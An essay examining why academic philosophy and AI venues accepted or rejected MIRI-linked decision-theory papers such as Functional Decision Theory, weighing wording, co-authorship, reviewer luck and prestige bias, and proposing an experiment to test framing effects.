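Most replies to Schwarz defend the theory and barely discuss the paper. In one of his examples, a victim can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT may advise refusing, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. Schwarz answers that this victim is already being blackmailed. A commenter objected in 2022 that FDT does advise paying if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Schwarz agreed, but said FDT would still advise against paying $1 to a sufficiently reliable blackmailer.

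Both are right. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000 and that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. A policy of paying costs $1, while a policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 multiplied by the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser by mistake. FDT recommends paying if that chance is above one in a million and refusing if it is below. CDT recommends paying in either case, because a victim who has already received the threat is choosing between losing $1 and losing $1,000,000.

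MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a harsher example. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has left a note saying that the bomb is on the left because the predictor expected the agent to go right. FDT recommends the left box, because an agent who would take it almost never finds a bomb there and saves $100. Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it, and that going left is best by the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. His reply is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks only the agent's present situation matters. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

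Schwarz also claims that FDT agents sometimes do worse. In his example, a person knows that having children would make his life miserable, though he would still prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, since otherwise his father would probably not have had him. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happier. A commenter replied that this comparison is unfair, because only the FDT agent's father reasons as his son does. Another defender changed the example on LessWrong so that father and son always share a theory. CDT fathers then have no children, and FDT agents do better. This answers the claim about performance, but FDT still gives the same advice in the original example.

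Schwarz has also partly retreated from his claim that Newcomb-type situations practically never arise in worlds like ours. In 2022, while discussing a reader's example about autopilots, he considered three pilots who control a plane by majority vote. Each has the same data and a tiny chance of being impaired. If one pilot votes to divert, the plane should land early, because something is wrong with one of them. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, which means one of them is impaired and diverting is better. CDT therefore seems to tell all three to divert on every flight. Schwarz called this perplexing and thought it was a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

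### The six objections

The objections in the report itself concern how Yudkowsky and Soares present and support the theory. The longest defence on LessWrong sets them aside as irrelevant to its purpose.

Schwarz thought that Yudkowsky and Soares moved between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and asking what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If the agent can see that a box is empty, then in ordinary English she would get nothing by taking only that box. But if FDT recommended taking only that box, the predictor would probably have filled it. Schwarz advised them to use only the second question, but the posted version still uses both. Its formula uses the scenario in which the agent carries out an act, while its explanation has her imagine a different output of her decision function. The replies do not address this objection, which Yudkowsky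 and Soares could have met by rewriting.

**How to suppose the impossible.** Like MacAskill, Schwarz objected that FDT relies on a mathematically false supposition, that a fixed algorithm gives a different output, without saying how to reason from it. He had three worries:

- In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be both empty and full.
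- The agent would remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that they rule out, so her beliefs would no longer be ordinary probabilities.
- Nobody has said whether FDT's advice on other problems stays fixed. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act because a different act would be useful in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false. That shows people can do something similar, but it doesn't supply a method. Demski explains that FDT was left partly vague on purpose, as an umbrella term for several theories. He considers updateless decision theory (UDT) clearer, because in a single-player game one can calculate how well each policy does on the agent's initial probabilities. He accepts that this leaves out games with several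 players and uncertainty about logic. His reply therefore answers the objection only for a narrower theory than the one the paper defends.

Defenders of the older theories can derive the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT uses a theorem of this kind from the philosopher James Joyce. Schwarz doubted that it could, because the theorem requires the agent to perform an act under the supposition used to evaluate it. In the blackmail example, if FDT recommended refusing, the agent would probably never be blackmailed and so would have nothing to refuse. Schwarz did not demand a new theorem, but he objected to the claim that FDT could use Joyce's, and none of the replies answers this objection.

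Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, though they acknowledge that they have no formal test of fairness. Schwarz replied that a defender of CDT would not call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. A commenter in 2022 compared decision problems to the small tests that programmers run on their code, and said that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz answered that somebody has to decide what counts as passing. Demski's standard is the highest expected utility on the agent's initial probabilities. This makes the claim precise, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the claim assumes what Yudkowsky and Soares set out to prove.

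**Missing predecessors.** Schwarz said that FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and a proposal in Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, and that the paper mentioned neither. He asked for an explanation of how they were related. The posted version lists six predecessors in one sentence, including a 1994 Gauthier article and Wei Dai's LessWrong post on UDT, but not Fisher or Gauthier's book. It doesn't explain how FDT differs from each of the six. Schwarz's complaint still applies to that version, though answering it would take only a page or so.

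Much of the paper argues that its rivals, CDT and EDT, sometimes give clearly wrong advice. Schwarz called these criticisms "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". For example, the paper cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death", a version of Death in Damascus in which the traveller can pay a little for a coin toss that Death cannot predict. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, CDT recommends not paying, although travellers who pay survive half the time and those who don't almost never survive. Schwarz replied that most defenders of CDT don't think it gets this case wrong. He also found errors, such as the claim that EDT requires an agent to do whatever she is certain she will do. The posted version contains a form of this claim, since its definition of EDT ignores any act with probability 0.

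### Whether outsider status mattered

Schwarz writes that the journal rejected the paper mainly because it was not clear and accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. He thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision. He notes that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, so a rejection needs little explanation.

He is reporting his own motives, and the editors made the decision. He knew Yudkowsky's reputation and says he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, though he admired much of his other work. His published account also omits some complaints about particular passages and notation. But he doesn't ask for the removal of a forum term or a reference to AI in any of the six objections. His main complaint about wording concerns "if" sentences, which philosophers of language have studied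 for decades.

In October 2022, Schwarz gave another reason for FDT's poor reception among philosophers, the "hubris" with which people usually defend it. He called this anecdotal and directed it at the commenter, who had accused him of major mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares also write confidently in their paper, calling FDT "entirely new" and describing the CDT agent as complaining about predictors while the FDT agent gets rich. A referee might react to that tone without mentioning it in a report.

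### The paper that the Journal of Philosophy accepted

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended the same theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in one of the field's leading journals. MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) announced the acceptance and mentioned a poll that ranked the journal second in philosophy.

| | "Functional Decision Theory", posted version | "Cheating Death in Damascus", published abstract |
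|---|---|---|
| Authors | Yudkowsky and Soares, of MIRI | Levinstein, an academic decision theorist, and Soares |
| Opening claim | FDT gains utility more reliably than CDT or EDT | CDT and EDT both face counterexamples |
| Other contributions | One account of rational choice for single agents and groups | New counterexamples, including one whose best act is causally dominated |
| Terms coined for the theory | Functional decision theory, subjunctive dependence | The same |

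An act is causally dominated if some alternative does better whatever the state of the world, as two-boxing does better than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A referee can assess the new counterexamples even if he rejects FDT, whereas Schwarz had complained that the other paper mostly revisited old ones. The abstract still calls FDT "novel", so that claim passed review, but the abstract does not show how the article deals with Gauthier and Fisher.

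The earlier conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) called the counterexamples "fatal", and MIRI announced that FDT outperformed all earlier theories in every case considered. The published abstract also drops "fatal". A manuscript of the paper with "JPhil" in its file name still has the word, so the change may have come late. The new wording fits Schwarz's point that defenders of the older theories don't accept such verdicts, but there is no record of who asked for the change.

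Having Levinstein as a co-author may have mattered as much as the text, since he knew the philosophical literature well and could have changed the arguments as well as the tone. The two papers probably also had different referees, and a paper rejected by one journal can be accepted by another without changes.

### Armstrong's seven journals

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on stopping learning agents safely, had no such success with "Anthropic Decision Theory", which he posted in 2011. Anthropic problems are about what to conclude from one's own existence or from waking up in a particular situation. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers toss a fair coin and put a woman to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes.

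A decision-based approach focuses on what she should do. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total, her expected gain is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 1.5x, so she should pay up to about 67 cents. If she cares about the average per waking, her expected gain is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), or 0.5 − x, so she should pay up to 50 cents. She can choose based on what she values without settling which probability is correct.

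Armstrong described the theory as a fragment of UDT. He presented it using assumptions that people who study anthropic problems would find natural, without the full justification of UDT, and at first hoped this would lead them to UDT. He sent it to Philosophical Quarterly, Philosophical Review, Mind, Synthese, Erkenntnis, the Journal of Philosophy and the Harvard Review of Philosophy. Some asked him to revise and resubmit, but all of them eventually rejected it, a few narrowly.

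By his account, some reviewers thought the paper unimportant, some were committed to treating anthropic problems as questions about probability, and others thought he explained it badly but disagreed about what was wrong with the explanation. He came to think that he had told specialists their question was meaningless, without citing work that might have supported this. He also blamed academics for staying in their own specialities. The reviews are not public, so his summary is the only evidence of what they contained. It suggests that translating a forum idea into a field's own terms is not enough when the conclusion dismisses the field's question.

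### A narrower paper in Synthese

Synthese, one of the journals that rejected Armstrong, accepted a paper with a much smaller claim, *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019). Oesterheld considers an agent that tries to earn the highest score from an overseer. The agent may use CDT or EDT to choose, and the overseer may use either to calculate the score. He asks which theory the whole system will follow.

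The agent's choice depends on what the overseer sees. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, an overseer who sees how much money the agent made bases the score on that amount, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one. An overseer who sees only the choice has to estimate the money. If she uses EDT, she gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for two. Choosing one box then causes a higher score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she uses CDT, she always scores two boxes 1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent takes both.

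| What the overseer sees | Whose theory the system follows |
|---|---|
| The payoff | The agent's |
| Only the choice | The overseer's |

Oesterheld proves this in a few lines for every combination of CDT and EDT. He says a large literature already exists on which theory an AI should follow, and draws attention to how one could build a chosen theory into an AI. Like the NeurIPS paper on similarity-based cooperation, this paper did not require referees to take a side on Newcomb's problem.

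Oesterheld's article has clear links to AI safety and the forums. Its keywords include "AI safety", and he cites Christiano's blog, Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory and Soares's personal website. He also cites Armstrong's rejected paper and the paper by Fisher that Schwarz found missing from "Functional Decision Theory". In a footnote, he calls the predictor "Omega", the forums' name for it. Acceptance took thirteen months. The article appeared in a special issue on decision theory and the future of AI, whose editors wanted papers of this kind, so its acceptance is weaker evidence of how Synthese would have treated it in an ordinary issue.

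### Wording, clarity and scope

Oesterheld's paper, which uses "Omega" and cites blogs, did better than Armstrong's, which had been translated out of forum vocabulary. This suggests that the vocabulary was not the main obstacle. The Journal of Philosophy also accepted the names that MIRI's researchers had coined for their theory. In these cases, at least, authors did not have to give up their terms or hide their interest in AI to publish in a philosophy journal.

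The evidence that clarity mattered is more direct, because Schwarz gave it as his main reason and named passages that the authors could have fixed. His complaint about Gauthier and Fisher suggests that how authors use earlier work matters, not just whether they cite it. The effect of scope is harder to assess. Oesterheld asked a small question and answered it completely, while Yudkowsky and Soares took on both established theories. But Levinstein and Soares also proposed a general theory with the same unsolved problem about impossible suppositions, and their paper was accepted. Broad scope may therefore hurt a paper's chances less when the paper also contains results that a sceptical referee can accept without accepting the whole theory.

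## Separating wording from other causes of acceptance

Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper on safe Pareto improvements dropped the vocabulary of Baumann's blog post. It also had an established computer scientist as co-author, new theorems and academic references, and it went to a conference that suited its subject. Any of these could explain why AAMAS accepted it. Luck could also explain it, because two groups of reviewers often reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

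### How much depends on the reviewers

Two experiments at NeurIPS measured this luck. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers in 2021. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers. These were the results:

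| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected, or authors withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected, or authors withdrew | 96 | 580 |

The two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%, compared with about 35% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. For 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection, so even a unanimous decision can depend on which committee reviews the paper.

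Committees sometimes disagreed because only one of them had noticed a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or close prior work. So a paper's acceptance doesn't mean the reviewers checked its novelty against the right literature.

Disagreement does not seem to have changed much since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public reviews from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, and found no robust trend between 2017 and 2025. The estimate comes from a model that somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports similar inconsistency. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

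### What a handful of decisions can show

The record contains no clear case of a paper that a venue rejected in forum language and later accepted with the same theorems in academic language. Even if it did, luck would be a serious alternative explanation. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and each accepted some that the other rejected. Of the papers one committee rejected, 14.9% got into the conference through the other with no change to the text. If better wording doubled that chance to 30%, one successful resubmission would justify moving from even odds to two-to-one odds that wording mattered. Several such cases would be strong evidence, provided that authors also reported the resubmissions that failed.

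Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Seven journals rejected Armstrong's paper on anthropic decision theory. If each accepts 5% of submissions, all seven would reject an average paper about 70% of the time.

Even if forum language lowered a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 15%, a study would need about 250 submissions with such language and 250 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The record has 21 accepted papers and almost no documented rejections.

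### University affiliation and established co-authors

Reviewers may trust a paper more if they know who wrote it. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested this at a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the anonymous reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, and then estimated how much the names changed the odds of a positive review:

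| Authors include | Odds of a positive review multiplied by | Chance of a positive review, if it would otherwise be 25% |
|---|---|---|
| A famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| Someone from a top university | 1.58 | 34% |
| Someone from a top company | 2.10 | 41% |

The experiment ended before reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured reviews, not final decisions. Some reviewers could also see author names when choosing which papers to bid on, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they knew the names.

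When a conference hides authors' names, reputation can affect reviewers mainly through preprints. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect at ICLR, which hides names but allows preprints. It found that ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions, and rose more steeply when a preprint had appeared before the reviews. The extra rise was only 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

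In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 ICLR papers with scores close to the line between acceptance and rejection. Among papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had a lower acceptance rate than those with one. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint revealed who wrote the paper, and 0.2 points otherwise. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that authors choose whether to post preprints, so the groups may differ in other ways. They also found no sign that authors from outside the top 25 institutions had faced a higher standard, since their accepted papers did not attract more citations.

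Effects of this size could explain an occasional acceptance for Oesterheld and Conitzer, but hardly most of them. Ten acceptances at a rate of 25% imply about 40 submissions. Even if all 40 had been borderline papers with preprints, a gap of 3.4 percentage points would account for only one or two acceptances. Both IJCAI 2023 papers appeared as preprints after the conference had made its decisions, so their reviewers probably could not look up the authors.

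Even when reviewers can't see names, an established co-author who knows what they expect can improve a paper before submission, and some of those improvements may be to the wording. If Conitzer suggested academic terms for an idea from a blog, a reader could not separate his influence from the effect of the wording by looking at the accepted paper.

Authors' names matter more where referees can see them. For *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent a finance journal a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his little-known former doctoral student. According to *Pandora's Box*, a later account of the study, 3,300 researchers were invited to review the paper and 821 agreed. Researchers were more willing to review it if the invitation named Smith (38.5%) than if it named nobody (30.7%) or Inoua (28.5%).

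Those who had agreed without seeing a name then received, at random, a version that named Smith, Inoua or nobody. Any difference between their verdicts therefore came from the name and not from who had been willing to review:

| Name on the paper | Share of referees who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

This was one paper, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case. Still, the difference between 48% and 65% suggests that referees may judge a paper more harshly when they can tell that its authors are little-known than when the names are hidden. Hiding names would not have fully protected MIRI's philosophy papers, because any referee who read LessWrong could have guessed who was defending functional decision theory (FDT).

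To tell affiliation apart from wording, one needs papers that have one without the other. The record has a few:

| | With an established academic co-author | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Kept terms from the forums or MIRI | Levinstein and Soares: accepted | Yudkowsky and Soares: rejected; Oesterheld in Synthese: accepted |
| Used academic terms | Oesterheld and Conitzer at AAMAS: accepted | DiGiovanni and Clifton: accepted; Armstrong: rejected |

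In this table, papers with an academic co-author succeeded and papers without one had mixed results, whichever vocabulary they used. This suggests that having an academic co-author mattered more than the wording. But the table compares only six papers across very different venues, and the first column may be missing rejections that nobody has made public.

### Theorems, references and venues

Baumann's post contained no theorems, while the AAMAS paper had several. Reviewers' separate scores might help distinguish the effect of the theorems from that of the wording, because better theorems should raise the score for technical quality and better wording should raise the score for clarity.

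Review scores may not cleanly separate a paper's wording from its substance. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), six AI models reviewed differently worded versions of the same papers. All six scored the more confidently worded versions higher for soundness, significance and evidence, but only three scored them higher for clarity. If human reviewers react the same way, a high soundness score doesn't prove that they were responding to the theorems. Schwarz's experience suggests that some react differently, since he thought the confidence of FDT's defenders had hurt its reception among philosophers.

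There is also some evidence that clarity affects reviewers consistently. In the 2014 experiment, reviewers stated their confidence in their own reviews. For accepted papers, this confidence had a correlation of 0.25 with later citations, compared with about 0.05 for quality scores. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers. Replacing an unfamiliar term with a standard one may therefore help because reviewers understand the paper better, even if they have nothing against the forums.

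A paper's references tend to improve along with its wording, because an author who learns the academic name for an idea will usually find the papers that use it. The best available evidence for separating their effects is a review that names the missing work, as Schwarz's report did with Fisher and Gauthier, because a reviewer who asks for a comparison with Fisher would still want it if the paper used only academic terms. A submission that added the references but kept its forum terms would be a better test.

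The choice of venue is harder to separate from wording, because it often depends on earlier rejections. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 in other venues. AAAI published 72, later NeurIPS conferences 15, IJCAI 14 and UAI 11. AAAI's deadline that year came six days after NeurIPS announced its decisions. An author who resubmitted in that time could not have changed much, so if AAAI accepted the paper, venue and luck are likelier explanations than revision. They may also explain why AAAI accepted some of the papers in this literature, but only their authors know whether another conference had rejected them first.

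### Cooperative AI as a recognised area

Between MIRI's early papers and the later successes, a research area formed around the same subject. In December 2020, researchers from DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere held a NeurIPS workshop called Cooperative AI. The organisers wanted machine learning researchers to study how agents can improve their joint welfare, and how cooperative skills can be dangerous, for example by enabling collusion and coercion. They listed the abilities that cooperation requires, including understanding other agents, making commitments and negotiating bargains. Research on program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements fits this description and can be presented without mentioning Newcomb's problem or superintelligence.

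The workshop also brought safety researchers together with established academics. Conitzer was one of its reviewers. Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on program equilibrium with van der Hoek and Witteveen, was listed as a panellist. Critch, who proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem at MIRI, co-wrote two accepted papers.

Cooperative AI later gained its own institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the area, supported the 2023 paper on imperfect recall by Tewolde and colleagues. Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon, and he and Oesterheld presented their research agenda, "Foundations of Cooperative AI," at AAAI 2023. By 2023, reviewers could therefore place such a paper in a known area without having to decide whether its question was worth asking, as they would have in 2014.

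This could explain why ten of the eleven papers in main proceedings date from 2021 or later, but the timing doesn't fit perfectly. AAMAS meets in spring and takes submissions the previous autumn, so Oesterheld and Conitzer almost certainly submitted their 2021 paper before the workshop. The number of main-track papers peaked at four in 2023, then fell to two in 2024 and one each in 2025 and 2026. If recognition of the area were the main cause, we might expect the number to keep growing, although figures this small may only reflect what a few people chose to write.

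The effect of wording is difficult to separate from the growth of the area, because an author who adopts the new phrase "cooperative AI" both changes the paper's framing and joins a recognised area. If the area's growth was the cause, papers that kept forum terms should also have done better after 2020, whereas only rewritten papers should have done better if the cause was wording.

### A direct test

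The most convincing evidence would come from showing reviewers the same result framed in two ways. Nobody appears to have published such a test with human reviewers. The closest study is *Style over Substance?*, which used AI reviewers and varied the papers' general style, not their links to a community.

In an earlier experiment, recounted by Tomkins and colleagues, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the psychology journals that had printed them, with invented authors and institutions. Three were recognised as repeats, and reviewers rejected eight of the other nine. Peters and Ceci did not also resubmit papers under the original names, and the NeurIPS experiments suggest that many of those would have been rejected too. The result is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice against unknown institutions than it is often taken to be.

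A test of framing could avoid this problem by using a mock conference, as *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) did. In that experiment, participants acted as reviewers and scored different versions of a paper that the researchers had made up. The same method could work here:

1. Collect about 20 unpublished results in decision theory or program equilibrium, so that reviewers can't recognise them.
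2. Write four versions of each paper, with either forum or academic terms and either a safety motive or an ordinary one. The theorems, proofs and references should be identical.
3. Ask people who know the field to check that the versions are equally clear.
4. Give each reviewer only one version of any paper, chosen at random, and mix in unrelated papers so that the purpose is not obvious.
5. Collect an overall score, a recommendation, and any earlier work that the reviewer thinks already contains the result.

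Four versions are needed because vocabulary and motive can vary separately. The last step would also test whether academic terms make reviewers more likely to call a result unoriginal, since those terms make the earlier literature easier to recall.

The number of reviews needed is manageable. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from the paper and how much from the reviewer. Based on their estimates, detecting a difference of about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale would take roughly 63 reviews of each kind if the two kinds came from different papers. Comparing versions of the same paper removes the variation in quality between papers, which reduces the number to about 34. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many.

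Reviewers at a mock conference may take less care because nothing depends on their decisions. An experiment at a real conference would be more realistic but raises ethical problems. Tomkins and colleagues decided that their experiment must not change any paper's chance of acceptance, so they rejected a design that put some papers under named review and others under anonymous review. The NeurIPS experiments suggest a partial solution. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either of two committees recommended it and the other found no fatal flaw, so no author lost anything by taking part. With the authors' consent, a conference could send each framing of a paper to a different committee and apply the same rule.

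The materials could first be tested inexpensively on AI reviewers. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of AI models can be considerably more consistent than human ones, so an experiment with them would need fewer reviews. But consistent reviewers can share a bias. When Zhao and colleagues asked five AI models to review 600 papers with different descriptions of the author, four gave scores 0.2 to 0.6 points higher to an eminent author than to an obscure one. The models have also probably been trained on a lot of text from LessWrong, so they may be more familiar with its terms than a typical game theorist is.

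Researchers could complement the experiment by searching ICLR submissions for words such as "updateless" and "acausal" and comparing those papers with others on similar subjects from the same year. This is possible because ICLR publishes its rejected papers with their reviews. There may be too few papers with these words to measure a penalty for using them reliably, but the reviews would show whether anyone objected to the words.
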